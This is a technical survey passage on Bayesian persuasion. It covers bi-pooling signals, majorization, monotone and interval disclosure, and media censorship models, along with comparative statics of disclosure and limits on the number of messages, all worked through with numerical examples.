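The survey *Extreme Points and Majorization* (Kleiner, Moldovanu and Strack, 2026) gives a shorter proof based on the integral curves that Gentzkow and Kamenica used to represent signals. Each signal corresponds to a convex curve in a band, and the top of the band is the curve for full disclosure. If an extreme curve leaves the top at a and returns at b, it consists of at most three straight pieces in between. If there are three, the first follows the tangent to the top at a, the last follows the tangent at b, and the middle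 piece joins them. The curve therefore has at most two kinks between a and b, and each kink is at a posterior mean.

Arieli and colleagues prove that every bi-pooling distribution is the only optimal distribution for some continuous payoff, so we can't shorten the list of bi-pooling signals without knowing something about the sender's payoff. To construct such a payoff u, take a convex function p that is straight on each pooled interval and strictly convex elsewhere, and let u equal p at the posterior means that the distribution induces and lie below p at all other points. The distribution is optimal by the verification theorem. It is the only optimal one because any other distribution would either induce a mean at which u is below p or pool states across a bend in p.

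### Which pairs of means are possible?

Not every pair of posterior means is available in a given interval. If the prior is uniform between a and b, Arieli and colleagues show that the sender can induce x and y, with x < y, if and only if both lie in the interval, its midpoint lies between them, and

y − x ≤ (b − a)/2.

To see why, suppose the sender first pools all states from a to 2x − a, which have a mean of x. The remaining states have a mean of x + (b − a)/2, the highest possible second mean for a signal that induces x and one other mean. If y is lower, he also sends the second message with some probability in the low states. This probability is the same in every low state, so the mean of the first message stays at x. As the probability rises, the mean of the second message falls towards the midpoint, so at some probability it equals y.

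To produce the means 1/3 and 2/3, the sender first sends one message for states below 2/3 and a second for the rest, which have a mean of 5/6. If he then sends the second message in a quarter of the low cases too, its mean falls to 2/3.

### Majorization and the search for prices

Kleiner, Moldovanu and Strack (2021), in the original *Extreme Points and Majorization*, independently found the same extreme points. Ozan Candogan had also shown that bi-pooling is optimal for payoffs made up of flat steps. Kleiner and colleagues use *majorization*, a way of comparing how variable two functions are. If h and f are non-decreasing functions on [0,1] with the same total integral, then h majorizes f if

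∫ₓ¹ h(t) dt ≥ ∫ₓ¹ f(t) dt for every x in [0,1].

Because the totals are equal, this is the same as requiring the integral of h from 0 to x to be no larger than that of f. So H is a mean-preserving contraction of F exactly when H majorizes F.

Kleiner and colleagues also study the reverse problem, in which one chooses a function that a given function majorizes. Such problems arise in auctions. They are easier to solve because the price function must be concave, and there is a smallest concave function above any payoff, which gives the solution directly. In persuasion the price function must be convex, and there is usually no smallest convex function above u. For example, if u is strictly concave, each of its tangents is a convex function on or above u, and each is lower than all the others at the point where it touches u. We therefore have to guess a price function and check it.

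Bi-pooling makes the guess easier. On an interval with two posterior means, p must be a straight line that touches u at both of them, which Arieli and colleagues call a *bi-tangent*. Most payoffs have only a few bi-tangents, and we can reject any whose two points of contact are too far apart for the interval. An S-shaped payoff has no usable bi-tangent, so upper censorship is enough. If u consists of k pieces, each convex or concave, the sender never needs to divide the states into more than 2k intervals.

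### M-shaped payoffs

A payoff is *M-shaped* if it is concave, then convex, then concave again. When the sender cares only about acceptance, the payoff has this shape if the density of outside options falls, rises and falls again. In that case, many receivers have very poor outside options, and another group has fairly good ones.

We can solve a whole family of such problems with a uniform prior. Let

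u(m) = −[(m − 1/2)² − d²]²,

where d is between 0 and 1/2. This payoff is 0 at its two peaks, 1/2 − d and 1/2 + d, and negative elsewhere. The opening example is the case d = 1/6. Although u is not increasing, we can add a steep upward line to it and rescale the result to get a distribution function G. This doesn't change the ranking of signals, because the average posterior mean is always 1/2.

If d is less than 1/4, the peaks are less than 1/2 apart, so the sender can induce both by bi-pooling the whole interval. Taking p = 0 proves that this is optimal.

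If d is greater than 1/4, the peaks are too far apart to be the only two means. Suppose the sender announces whether the state is above or below 1/2, so the means are 1/4 and 3/4. The natural price function is then a V formed by the tangents to u at these two means, with its corner at m = 1/2. The V lies on or above u if d² is at most 3/32, which means that d is at most about 0.306.

For larger d, the bottom of the V would be below u in the middle, where u is convex. The sender should then reveal some middle states and pool the states at each end separately. The tangency condition for censorship must hold at both cutoffs. With d = 0.4, he reveals the states between about 0.41 and 0.59, and the two pools have means of about 0.21 and 0.79. Kolotilin (2018) gives the general conditions for revealing moderate states and hiding extreme ones to be optimal.

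### Discrete states

The bi-pooling theorem assumes that no single state has positive probability. This fails with finitely many states, and the sender may then have to randomise, as the prosecutor does. *Mixtures of Mean-Preserving Contractions* (Whitmeyer 2019) shows that with n states, any contraction with more than n posterior means is a mixture of contractions with at most n, so the sender never needs more than n means.

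Take the payoff G(m) = 3m² − 2m³ from the running example, and let the state be 0, 0.01 or 1 with probabilities 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. For this G, the tangent at y meets the graph again at c when c + 2y = 3/2. The best signal is upper censorship with 0.01 as the cutoff state, so the pool mean must be 0.745. The sender gets this mean by revealing state 0 and pooling state 1 with state 0.01, which he pools about 52 percent of the time and reveals otherwise. His payoff is about 0.564.

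Now suppose he can't randomise. His best signal is to reveal 0.01 and pool 0 with 1, which gives him about 0.563. He loses very little because states 0 and 0.01 are almost equally bad, so he can use the difference between them in place of a coin toss. But this signal gives state 0 a better message than state 0.01. If he can't do that either, his best signal is to reveal 0 and pool 0.01 with 1, and his payoff falls to about 0.545. This example adapts one from *On Monotone Persuasion* (Kolotilin, Li and Zapechelnyuk, 2024).

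### When higher states may never get lower messages

Kolotilin, Li and Zapechelnyuk call a signal *monotone* if it sends only one message in each state and never sends a lower message in a higher state. A monotone signal therefore divides the states into revealed and pooled intervals.

There are several reasons to require this. A bank regulator may be unable to randomise scores in a way that others can verify, or to justify giving a weaker bank a higher score. Arieli and colleagues note that a bank might sue if a riskier bank got a better rating, or might take unnecessary risks to improve its own. Similarly, if grades used the signal that separates the states between 1/12 and 7/12 from the rest, a student just above 1/12 could get a better grade by doing slightly worse. In some other models, monotonicity follows from the participants' incentives, so it isn't a separate assumption.

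When the sender can use only monotone signals, concavification and price functions no longer solve the sender's problem, because a mixture of two monotone signals is usually not monotone. Kolotilin and colleagues instead show that any monotone signal outside a small class is worse than some signal in that class. With discrete states and an S-shaped payoff, the class consists of upper censorship signals that always reveal or always pool the cutoff state.

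With a continuum of states and an M-shaped payoff, the best signal takes the form of *interval disclosure*, which reveals the states between two cutoffs, pools those below the lower cutoff, and separately pools those above the upper one. If the two cutoffs coincide, the signal is a *cutoff rule* and announces only whether the state is above or below the cutoff. If one pool contains every state, there is no disclosure.

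Restricting the sender to monotone signals does not lower his payoff if interval disclosure is already the best unrestricted signal. If the best unrestricted signal induces two means that no cutoff can produce, the best monotone signal is a cutoff rule or no disclosure, and it gives him a strictly lower payoff. This happens when the prior is spread out enough compared with the distance between the two points where the bi-tangent touches u.

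In the family of M-shaped payoffs above, we can work out which of the two he should choose. Under a cutoff rule with cutoff c, the variance of the posterior mean is v = c(1 − c)/4, and the sender's payoff is

−d⁴ + (2d² − 1/4)v + 3v².

This is convex in v, so its maximum is at either v = 0 (no disclosure) or v = 1/16 (a cutoff of 1/2). The cutoff of 1/2 is better if d² > 1/32, or d is above about 0.177. The complete solution is as follows.

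| Distance d of each peak from 1/2 | Best signal | Best monotone signal |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.177 | Bi-pooling at the two peaks | No disclosure |
| 0.177 to 0.25 | Bi-pooling at the two peaks | Cutoff at 1/2 |
| 0.25 to 0.306 | Cutoff at 1/2 | Cutoff at 1/2 |
| Above 0.306 | Reveal the middle, pool each end | Reveal the middle, pool each end |

The loss from using only intervals can also depend on how many messages the sender has. An example in *No Extra Signals Needed* (2026) has a uniform prior and two rewarded posterior means, just above 1/4 and just below 3/4. Suppose they are 0.26 and 0.74, and the sender gets 1 at each of them and 0 at all other means. With two overlapping messages, he always gets 1. With two intervals, he can induce only one of the rewarded means, and his expected payoff is at most 0.52. With three intervals, he can split the states at 0.52 and 0.96, which induces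 both rewarded means and raises his expected payoff to 0.96.

### Censoring newspapers

Kolotilin and colleagues apply their results to a government that wants public support. The state is the government's quality, and citizens differ in how good it must be for them to support it. Each newspaper has a standard c and endorses the government if its quality is at least c. The government can ban newspapers but can't change what they print. A citizen who reads all the remaining papers learns which two neighbouring standards the quality lies between. The government can therefore produce only monotone signals.

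If there is a newspaper for every standard and society is polarised so that the payoff is M-shaped, the government may do best to ban every paper, or every paper except one with a moderate standard. The ban covers even the papers that endorse the government most readily, because its supporters would back it without any endorsement but might stop if they saw even a friendly paper refuse to endorse it.

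A government with more control could do better. When d = 1/6, it could let citizens learn only whether the papers with standards 1/12 and 7/12 agree. They disagree exactly when the quality is between 1/12 and 7/12, so this produces the signal from the opening example. It could also keep only the paper with standard 2/3 and force it to print an endorsement a quarter of the time, regardless of quality. Both methods give posterior means of 1/3 and 2/3, but neither is monotone in the sense of Kolotilin and colleagues.

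### A weaker kind of monotonicity

The forced endorsements do satisfy a weaker requirement. Arieli and colleagues call a signal monotone if a higher state always leads to a better lottery over posterior means in the sense of *first-order stochastic dominance*, so that for any threshold, the higher state is at least as likely to produce a posterior mean above it. The forced endorsements are monotone because a government of quality below 2/3 gets an endorsement a quarter of the time, and a better government always gets one.

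Under this definition, some monotone signal is always optimal. This follows because some bi-pooling signal is optimal, and the construction that tests whether two means are possible always produces a monotone signal. The construction sends the higher message with some fixed probability in low states and with certainty in high states. Kolotilin and colleagues cite a stronger version of the result that also holds for discrete states.

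Whether the weaker definition is acceptable depends on why we want monotonicity. The weaker definition removes the incentive to become worse, because a lower state never improves the odds of a good message. But a weak bank can still get a higher rating than a stronger one by luck, so the stronger bank might still sue. The definition also requires a regulator who can randomise in a way that others trust. If we rule out randomisation, the two definitions coincide. Arieli and colleagues show that an optimal signal of this kind then exists only if some division of the states into revealed and pooled intervals is optimal.

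## What makes the sender reveal more or less?

A sender who starts to care about the receiver, or who faces a more sympathetic receiver, will usually want a different signal. To say whether the new signal reveals more, we need a way to rank signals by how informative they are.

### Ranking signals

Signal A is *more informative* than signal B if B's distribution of posterior means is a mean-preserving contraction of A's. A's integral curve is then at least as high as B's everywhere, so in the outside-option model A is at least as good as B for every receiver.

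Many pairs of signals cannot be ranked by informativeness. With a uniform prior, one such pair is an announcement of whether the state is above or below 1/2 and upper censorship with a cutoff of 1/4. A receiver whose outside option is 1/2 expects to gain 0.125 from the announcement and about 0.094 from censorship. A receiver whose outside option is 1/4 expects to gain 0.25 from the announcement and about 0.281 from censorship. The two receivers prefer different signals, so neither signal is more informative than the other. Any two upper censorship signals can be ranked, because the one with the higher cutoff reveals more.

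The ranking compares signals only by how informative they are about the mean, so a higher-ranked signal can hide something that a lower-ranked one reveals, as Curello and Sinander (2026) show in *The comparative statics of persuasion*. With a uniform prior, a sender with payoff −m² wants the posterior mean to stay at 1/2. He can keep it there by revealing nothing, or by revealing only whether the state lies between 1/4 and 3/4. If his payoff changes to the G of the running example, he switches to upper censorship at 1/4, which is more informative about the mean. But a receiver who learns only that the state is above 1/4 can't tell whether it is below 3/4. David Blackwell's stricter ranking requires a signal to be better for every decision-maker, including those who care about more than the mean, so it does not rank censorship above the signal about the middle states. The weaker ranking is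 enough here because the sender and receiver care only about the mean.

### What moves the cutoff

If u is S-shaped, the best signal is upper censorship, so the sender reveals less exactly when the best cutoff falls. "Censorship as Optimal Persuasion", by Kolotilin and colleagues, identifies several changes that lower the cutoff.

The sender may become *more risk averse*, which means that his new payoff is u₂ = φ(u₁), where u₁ is his old payoff and φ is increasing and concave. Let c be his old cutoff, between 0 and 1, and y the mean of the pool. The tangency condition says that u₁′(y)(y − c) = u₁(y) − u₁(c). Multiplying both sides by φ′(u₁(y)) gives

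u₂′(y)(y − c) = φ′(u₁(y)) [u₁(y) − u₁(c)] ≤ u₂(y) − u₂(c).

The inequality holds because a concave φ is at least as steep below u₁(y) as at u₁(y). The left side is the benefit of raising the pool's mean by revealing its lowest states, and the right side is the cost. At the old cutoff, the benefit no longer exceeds the cost. If u₂ is also S-shaped, his payoff has a single peak as a function of the cutoff, so the best cutoff is now at most c.

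The payoff may also *shift to the left*, so that u₂(m) = u₁((m − α)/β) with α ≤ 0 and 0 < β ≤ 1. Each posterior mean then gives the sender the payoff that a higher one gave before. Choosing a cutoff c and a pool mean y on the new curve is like choosing a higher cutoff and a higher pool mean on the old one. On an S-shaped curve, once raising the cutoff stops benefiting the sender, raising it further does not benefit him either. So the best cutoff again falls or stays the same.

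When the sender cares only about acceptance, u = G and both changes mean the receiver is easier to persuade. G becomes more risk averse if the ratio of the new density to the old one falls as r rises, so that poor outside options become relatively more common. It shifts to the left if every outside option falls by the same amount, the same proportion, or both. In the running example, if every outside option falls by 0.1, the best cutoff falls from 0.25 to 0.1. If they all fall by 1/6 or more, the sender reveals nothing. A lower pool mean is now enough to persuade most receivers, so the sender can put worse states in the pool.

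### Caring about the receiver

Now let the sender give weight ρ to the receiver's welfare, so that u(m) = G(m) + ρ ∫₀ᵐ G(r) dr. If g is log-concave, Kolotilin and colleagues prove that the sender reveals less when ρ falls. They do so by showing that a lower ρ makes u more risk averse. The usual inverse measure of risk aversion is

u″/u′ = (g′ + ρg) / (g + ρG),

which rises with ρ if g² ≥ g′G, and every log-concave g satisfies this. They also show that, with log-concave g, a leftward shift in the outside options still reduces disclosure when ρ is not zero.

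The running example shows how large the effect is. With a uniform prior, the sender gains from raising the cutoff c as long as

1 − 4c + ρ(1 − c)(5 + 11c)/8 > 0.

If ρ = 0, the best cutoff is the familiar 1/4. If ρ = 1, it solves 11c² + 26c − 13 = 0, so c ≈ 0.424.

| Weight ρ | Cutoff | Pool mean | Probability of acceptance | Receiver's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.081 | 0.540 | 0.516 | 0.106 |
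| 0 | 0.250 | 0.625 | 0.526 | 0.127 |
| 1 | 0.424 | 0.712 | 0.520 | 0.141 |
| 5 | 0.757 | 0.878 | 0.503 | 0.150 |

Raising the sender's goodwill toward the receiver from ρ = 0 to ρ = 1 lowers the probability of acceptance by only about 0.006 and raises the receiver's payoff by about 0.014, more than half of what she would gain from full disclosure. A sender who wants the receiver to do badly reveals less than one who is indifferent to her payoff, and at ρ = −1.6 or below he reveals nothing.

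The sender never fully discloses the state, whatever the weight ρ, because u is always concave near 1. Even at ρ = 10, the sender pools the states above about 0.864.

### Which media outlets does a government ban?

The government that banned newspapers in a polarised society had an M-shaped payoff. Kolotilin and colleagues study the same kind of censorship with an S-shaped payoff, which lets them determine when the government bans more newspapers.

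The state ω is again the government's quality, and there is an outlet for every standard between 0 and 1. Outlets with high standards are the most critical. A citizen of type r gains ω − r from supporting the government, so r is the citizen's outside option. G is the distribution of types among citizens.

The government chooses which outlets to ban before anyone knows its quality. It may block websites, withdraw licences or arrest editors. If it chose its bans after learning its quality, a government of the highest quality would lift them all to prove itself. The next best would then have to do the same, and so on down, until citizens learned the truth.

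If m is the citizens' posterior mean, a share G(m) of them support the government. It values this support at B(G(m)), where B is increasing, and gives weight ρ to the citizens' own welfare:

u(m) = B(G(m)) + ρ ∫₀ᵐ G(r) dr.

If the government's payoff is an S-shaped function of the quality citizens expect, the government bans every outlet whose standard is above some cutoff and permits the rest. When the government's quality is below the cutoff, citizens learn it exactly, because the permitted outlets with lower standards approve and those with higher standards criticise. When quality is above the cutoff, every permitted outlet approves, so citizens learn only that it is above the cutoff.

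With the numbers of the running example, B(G) = G and ρ = 0, the government bans all outlets with standards above 1/4. Under a free press, about 22 percent of citizens would support a government of quality 0.3, and 97 percent would support one of quality 0.9. Under censorship, 68 percent support either government. Censorship raises average support from 50 to about 53 percent.

Kolotilin and colleagues give conditions under which two kinds of government ban the most critical outlets. A government that cares only about support, perhaps because it needs a majority, does so if both g and the slope of B are log-concave. This condition allows B to be a smoothed jump at 50 percent. A government that values each additional supporter equally, and may also care about welfare, does so if g is log-concave. Both governments ban more outlets when citizens' types shift to the left, meaning that citizens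 become more favourable to the government. The second also bans more when it cares less about welfare.

So the model predicts that a popular government censors more than an unpopular one with the same aims, even though it has less criticism to fear. Its supporters need little good news to stay loyal, so it can censor news about a wider range of qualities. In the example, if every citizen's r falls by 1/6, the government bans the whole press. Kolotilin and colleagues do not test this prediction on data.

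Some of the model's simplifications don't affect its results. A citizen choosing between two actions needs only the outlet whose verdict would change her mind, so the outcome is the same if she follows just that one. The government wouldn't gain from adding noise to the news or giving different citizens different news, because upper censorship is already the best of all signals. The results also extend to a finite number of outlets.

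Other omissions could change the answer. The model assumes that banning an outlet takes no resources and following the news takes no effort. In practice, citizens might stop watching uninformative news, and a government with limited resources would have to decide which outlets to ban first. The model also assumes that outlets keep the same standards whatever the government does, so none softens its coverage to avoid a ban. Finally, no citizen's best action depends on what other citizens do, as it might in a protest.

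### A general condition for revealing no less

These results compare S-shaped payoffs with one another. Curello and Sinander ask which changes to a payoff, S-shaped or not, lead the sender to reveal more under every prior.

It is natural to look at convexity, since a sender with a convex payoff gains from spreading out posterior means. They define a weak version of "less convex". A payoff u is *coarsely less convex* than v if the following holds for every x < y. Whenever

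u(αx + (1 − α)y) ≤ αu(x) + (1 − α)u(y) for every α between 0 and 1,

the same inequalities hold for v, and they are strict for v wherever they are strict for u. In a graph, if the chord from x to y never passes below u, it must never pass below v either.

Priors with only two possible states, x and y, explain the definition. Under such a prior, full disclosure is optimal exactly when the chord from x to y lies on or above the payoff. So under the definition, if full disclosure is optimal for a sender with payoff u, it is also optimal for a sender with payoff v. If this failed for some x and y, changing u to v would make the sender reveal strictly less under some two-state prior.

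Curello and Sinander also prove that if u is coarsely less convex than v, then under every prior, a change from u to v never leads the sender to choose a strictly less informative signal. The proof is short if v − u is convex and each payoff has a unique best distribution, H for u and K for v. Suppose K were strictly less informative than H. Replacing K with H would raise the average of u, because H is best for u. It would not lower the average of v − u, because H is more spread out and v − u is convex. So it would raise the average of v, which contradicts K being best for v.

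Usually, u is called less convex than v if v = φ(u) for some increasing convex φ, which is the reverse of the change in risk aversion above. This is sufficient for u to be coarsely less convex than v, but it does not cover many changes that clearly lead to more disclosure. For example, suppose the sender's payoff changes from u(m) = −(m − 1/2)², which is concave, to v(m) = u(m) + 2m², which is convex. The sender then goes from revealing nothing to revealing everything, but v is not a function of u, because u(0) = u(1) while v(0) ≠ v(1).

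Under the usual definition, adding a linear term to u changes u″/u′, and hence the measured risk aversion, even though it leaves the sender's ranking of signals unchanged. The coarse definition is unaffected because a linear term adds the same amount to the curve and its chords at each point. It also covers every case in which v is u plus a convex function, including an increase in ρ, whether or not g is log-concave.

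### Why a more convex payoff may not mean more disclosure

The guarantee allows the new signal to be neither more nor less informative than the old one. To see how this can happen, take a uniform prior and

u(m) = −[(m − 1/2)² − 1/16]².

This is one of the M-shaped payoffs solved earlier, and its peaks are at 1/4 and 3/4, both with height zero. The sender's best signal reveals only whether the state is above or below 1/2.

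Adding (1/2 − m)⁴ to the payoff u for m below 1/2, and leaving the rest unchanged, gives a new payoff v. The added function is convex, so v is coarsely more convex than u. The addition also makes v convex up to about 0.64, so v is S-shaped. The best signal is therefore upper censorship, and the tangency condition gives a cutoff of about 0.443.

The sender now reveals each state below 0.443, which he used to pool. But he no longer tells the receiver whether a state of 0.46 is above or below 1/2, because he has moved the states just below 1/2 into the upper pool. Under u, he earned zero from these states in the lower pool. Once he prefers to reveal the low states, that pool no longer exists, and he would earn about −0.004 from revealing a state just below 1/2. Adding a few such states to the upper pool barely lowers his payoff from that pool, because the payoff is flat at the peak of 3/4.

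Curello and Sinander use a construction of this kind to find exactly which payoffs u cause the problem, among smooth payoffs made up of finitely many strictly convex or concave pieces. Their condition, the *crater property*, is that wherever u is concave, then convex, then concave again, any tangent to the left concave piece and any tangent to the right one cross on or below the graph of u. If u has this property, every change to a coarsely more convex payoff makes the sender's signal more informative, whatever the prior. If u lacks it, some such change and some prior produce two signals that can't be ranked.

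S-shaped payoffs contain no stretch of this kind, so they have the crater property. The same is true of payoffs that are concave and then convex, and of *W-shaped* payoffs, which are convex, then concave, then convex. This strengthens the results of Kolotilin and colleagues, because the sender reveals more when an S-shaped payoff becomes more convex, even if the new payoff is not S-shaped.

The reverse holds much less generally. When the original payoff becomes coarsely less convex, the sender is sure to reveal less under every prior only if the original payoff was convex or concave throughout. The last example, read in reverse, shows that an S-shaped payoff can become M-shaped. A claim that greater risk aversion reduces disclosure therefore needs an assumption about the new payoff. For example, if the new payoff is S-shaped, the sender reveals less whatever the shape of the old one.

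With a two-state prior, a coarsely more convex payoff always leads to more disclosure, without any condition on shape. For every other prior, there is a counterexample in which u is M-shaped and v is S-shaped. If the payoff depends on two or more features of the belief, such as its mean and variance, an S-shape no longer guarantees that a coarsely more convex payoff leads to more disclosure. Only payoffs that are concave or convex throughout guarantee it.

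The theory still yields some new predictions. In Zapechelnyuk's model of quality certification, a regulator designs ratings to benefit consumers. Curello and Sinander show that, for certain distributions of consumers' outside options, ratings should become more informative when quality becomes costlier to produce. They are less hopeful about predicting the choices of a person who acquires her own information and whose payoff is its value minus its cost. If the cost falls by a convex function, she never chooses to learn strictly less. But she may choose to learn different things, and simple assumptions about value and cost seldom rule this out.

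### Changing the prior

If the prior becomes more spread out, we might expect the sender to reveal more, because there is more to reveal. The prior can spread out because the sender gets better information. If ω is his best estimate of some underlying fact, a more accurate test spreads out the distribution of ω.

Curello and Sinander prove that no change of this kind has a reliable effect. For any two different priors that have no atoms and give every interval of states positive probability, there is some payoff for which moving from one prior to the other does not make the best signal more informative.

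In the running example, suppose a better test shows that half of the states the sender had placed between 0.1 and 0.2 are 0.1 lower and the other half 0.1 higher. The prior is now more spread out, with more states just above the old cutoff of 1/4, so the pool above that cutoff has a lower mean. The sender raises the cutoff to about 0.259, which brings the pool mean up to about 0.620, still below the old 0.625. A more informative signal can't have a lower maximum posterior mean, so the new signal is not more informative than the old one.

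### Does closer alignment lead to more disclosure?

A sender who gives more weight to the receiver's payoff reveals more in the running example. Curello and Sinander look for a general version of this result by letting the sender's payoff from each action change to an increasing function of his old payoff and the receiver's payoff. If this function is convex, as it is when he adds ρ times her payoff to his own, his payoff as a function of m becomes coarsely more convex, because the receiver's expected payoff is always convex in m. The sender therefore never reveals strictly less, and he reveals more if his original payoff had the crater property.

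Without convexity, a sender who starts to care about the receiver's payoff may reveal less to her. For example, a sender who dislikes inequality might value an improvement in her payoff more when she is doing badly than when she is doing well. Suppose the receiver's payoff from action a is 2aω − a², so she chooses a = m and expects m². If the sender gets a²/10, his payoff is m²/10 and he reveals everything. If he also values the fourth root of her expected payoff, his payoff becomes m²/10 + √m, which is concave on [0,1], so he reveals nothing.

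Kamenica and Gentzkow had already noted that closer alignment can reduce communication, in contrast to earlier work on strategic communication. This can also happen when the receiver's preferences move towards the sender's. If the judge comes to share some of the prosecutor's taste for convictions and convicts whenever the probability of guilt is at least 0.3, the prior is already enough for a conviction. The prosecutor then has no need to investigate and tells her nothing.

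## What changes when the sender's signals are limited from outside?

So far, the only restriction on the sender's signal has been monotonicity. In practice, a law may force him to disclose something, a rating scale may have only a few grades, or a privacy rule may forbid some messages. This section takes such limits as given and compares each result with the unrestricted optimum. In the running example, the unrestricted optimum reveals the states below 1/4 and pools the rest, for a payoff of 0.526.

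### A minimum and a maximum of information

In *The Economics of Convex Function Intervals*, Augias and Uhe require H to be at least as informative as a given distribution H₀ and no more informative than another, H₁. A disclosure law might set the minimum, and the cost of gathering information might set the maximum.

Each signal corresponds to a convex curve, I(x) = ∫₀ˣ H(t) dt, in a band between no disclosure and full disclosure. The minimum raises the bottom of the band and the maximum lowers the top. The sender therefore chooses a convex function that lies between two others. If we integrate his payoff by parts twice, we get

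∫ u dH = u(1) − u′(1)(1 − E[ω]) + ∫₀¹ u″(x) I(x) dx.

The first two terms are the same for every signal, so the sender wants the curve to be high where u is convex and low where u is concave. If u is convex everywhere, he chooses the top of the band and reveals as much as he is allowed to, and if u is concave everywhere, he chooses the bottom and reveals as little as he is allowed to.

For other payoffs, some extreme point is again optimal, because the payoff is linear in I. Augias and Uhe show that an extreme curve follows the top or the bottom of the band, except on intervals where it is a straight line. Each straight piece is either tangent to the top or a chord whose ends each lie on the bottom or join a tangent piece. If no minimum information is required, these curves are the bi-pooling signals. A minimum adds two possibilities. Where the curve follows the bottom, the sender releases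 only the required information. Where a chord joins two points a and b on the bottom, he takes each required posterior mean between a and b and splits it into a and b.

A maximum H₁ on its own changes very little. The contractions of H₁ are the distributions that a sender with prior H₁ could produce, so we can solve the original problem with H₁ in place of F.

### Why a stricter minimum reveals more than it requires

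Now let u be S-shaped and let the maximum be full disclosure. The sender wants a high curve up to the inflection point and a low one after it, but a convex curve cannot drop suddenly. The best curve follows the top curve up to a cutoff c, then follows the tangent at c until it meets the bottom curve at some point h, and follows the bottom curve from there. If the law requires no disclosure, h is the pool mean y and the signal is ordinary upper censorship.

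Raising c slightly lifts the straight piece at each x between c and h at the rate f(c)(x − c). The sender's payoff therefore changes at the rate

f(c) ∫_c^h (x − c) u″(x) dx = f(c) [u(c) + u′(h)(h − c) − u(h)].

This is the earlier formula for W′(c) with h in place of y, so the tangency condition holds with the same substitution. A stricter minimum raises the bottom of the band, so the straight piece meets it sooner and h falls. Because u is concave around h, the tangent to u at a lower h has a lower value at c. The bracket, which was zero at the old cutoff, is now positive, so the sender raises the cutoff. This argument underlies Augias and Uhe's result that a stricter minimum never shrinks the region of full disclosure.

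Suppose a law requires the sender of the running example to disclose whether the state is above 3/4. Since u is concave above 3/4, he pools those states at a mean of 7/8. His main pool now runs from c to 3/4, so its mean is h = (c + 3/4)/2. For this G the tangency condition is c + 2h = 3/2, which gives c = 3/8 and h = 9/16. His payoff falls from 0.526 to about 0.505.

The sender now reveals each state between 1/4 and 3/8 exactly, even though the law does not apply to these states. He used to hide them among excellent states, which the law has removed from the pool. In the old pool, with mean 5/8, hiding the state 0.3 gained him 0.468 and lost him 0.457 by lowering the pool's mean. In the new pool, with mean 9/16, hiding it would gain him 0.377 and lose him 0.388.

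Informativeness here again concerns only the mean, so a law requiring the sender to announce whether the state lies between 1/4 and 3/4 would set no minimum on it. But if enforced literally, the law would forbid him to pool all the states above 1/4. The theory of convex curves does not cover that kind of rule.

### Only a few messages

Credit ratings, school grades and hygiene scores have a fixed number of categories. Aybas and Turkel (2019), in *Persuasion with Coarse Communication*, cite a survey of the fifty largest US banks, in which the number of grades in a bank's internal rating system ranged from two to the low twenties.

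Suppose the sender of the running example has two messages and divides the states at s. The posterior means are s/2 and (1 + s)/2, and his payoff works out as

1/2 + s(1 − s)(1 − 2s)/4.

This is highest at s = (3 − √3)/6 ≈ 0.211, the root of 6s² − 6s + 1 = 0 below 1/2, where the payoff is about 0.524. One binary announcement gives him 91 percent of what he could gain from persuasion with unlimited messages.

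| Messages | Cutoffs | Sender's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0.5000 |
| 2 | 0.211 | 0.5241 |
| 3 | 0.113 and 0.238 | 0.5257 |
| No limit | Reveals every state below 0.250 | 0.5264 |

Lyu, Suen and Zhang (2023), in *Coarse Information Design*, show that with an S-shaped payoff it is still best to divide the states into intervals, and that the top cutoff is never above the unrestricted one. The tangents to u at two neighbouring posterior means must cross at the best cutoff between them, or the sender would gain by moving the cutoff state to the other message. With two messages, both tangents equal 0.091 at the cutoff of 0.211. Revealing that state exactly would give the sender 0.115, but he has no separate message for it. Since the lower group is worth less to him than exact disclosure, he lowers the cutoff and moves some states that he would rather reveal into the upper pool.

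If u is strictly convex, the sender would like to reveal everything and has to decide where to be precise. He uses all N messages and divides the states into N intervals. If xₖ and xₖ₊₁ are the means on either side of the cutoff sₖ, the crossing of the tangents implies

sₖ = ∫ t u″(t) dt / ∫ u″(t) dt, with both integrals running from xₖ to xₖ₊₁.

Each mean is an average of states weighted by the prior density, and each cutoff is an average of the values between two means, weighted by the curvature of u. Lyu and colleagues call this property *dual expectations*. The intervals tend to be narrow where states are likely or where u bends sharply. If f and u″ are both log-concave, the intervals widen steadily on either side of the narrowest one. With a uniform prior and constant curvature, they all have the same width.

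A limit on messages can also create a conflict of interest that does not arise when signals are unrestricted. Let the prior be uniform and G(r) = r². The sender's payoff is m² and the receiver's is m³/3. Both are convex, so both parties prefer full disclosure to any other signal. With only two messages, the sender would divide the states at 1/2 and the receiver at 1/√3 ≈ 0.577. She cares more about precision in high states because she is more likely to accept there. Lyu and colleagues find the same disagreement between a buyer and a seller whenever the density of the buyer's cost shock is log-concave and increasing.

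For payoffs of any other shape, some bi-pooling signal with at most N means is optimal. If the sender must use intervals, he can lose much more. *No Extra Signals Needed* proves that, with a uniform prior and payoffs that are never negative, he still gets at least half of the best possible payoff with two messages and at least two-thirds with three or more.

### What is one more message worth?

Aybas and Turkel allow the payoff U to depend on the whole belief, with finitely many states. With k messages, the sender can average U over at most k posteriors, and the best such average replaces the concave closure. They call this *k-concavification*. With three states and two messages, for example, both posteriors lie on a straight line through the prior in the triangle of beliefs, so the sender can concavify U along each such line and choose the best line.

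They also bound the value of an extra message. Measure payoffs so that the lowest possible payoff is zero, and let V(k) be the best payoff with k messages. Take the best signal with k + 1 messages and merge the two that contribute least to the sender's payoff. Together these two contribute at most a share 2/(k + 1) of the total, and the merged message contributes at least zero. So V(k) is at least (k − 1)/(k + 1) times V(k + 1), or

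V(k + 1) − V(k) ≤ 2V(k)/(k − 1).

A third message can therefore at most triple the payoff, and a twelfth can add at most 20 percent. In the running example a third message adds only 0.0016, but in other problems the gain comes close to the bound. Suppose a patient has one of three equally likely illnesses and accepts a treatment only if she is at least 90 percent sure that it matches. A doctor who wants her to accept some treatment can use three messages to name the illness, and he then succeeds every time. With two messages he can recommend only one treatment. If each message recommended a different treatment, patients with the third illness would also have to receive one of them, and the two recommendations could not both be convincing. He then succeeds with probability (1/3)/0.9 ≈ 0.37.

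A cap on the number of messages can also make the best signal much harder to find. *Persuasion with Limited Communication* (2016) proves that, for general persuasion problems with such a cap, even getting within a constant factor of the best payoff is NP-hard. The one-dimensional problem with an S-shaped payoff is easier because the sender only has to find N − 1 cutoffs.

### Constraints that must hold on average

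Many other limits have the form

Σₛ τ(s) A(μₛ) ≥ a,

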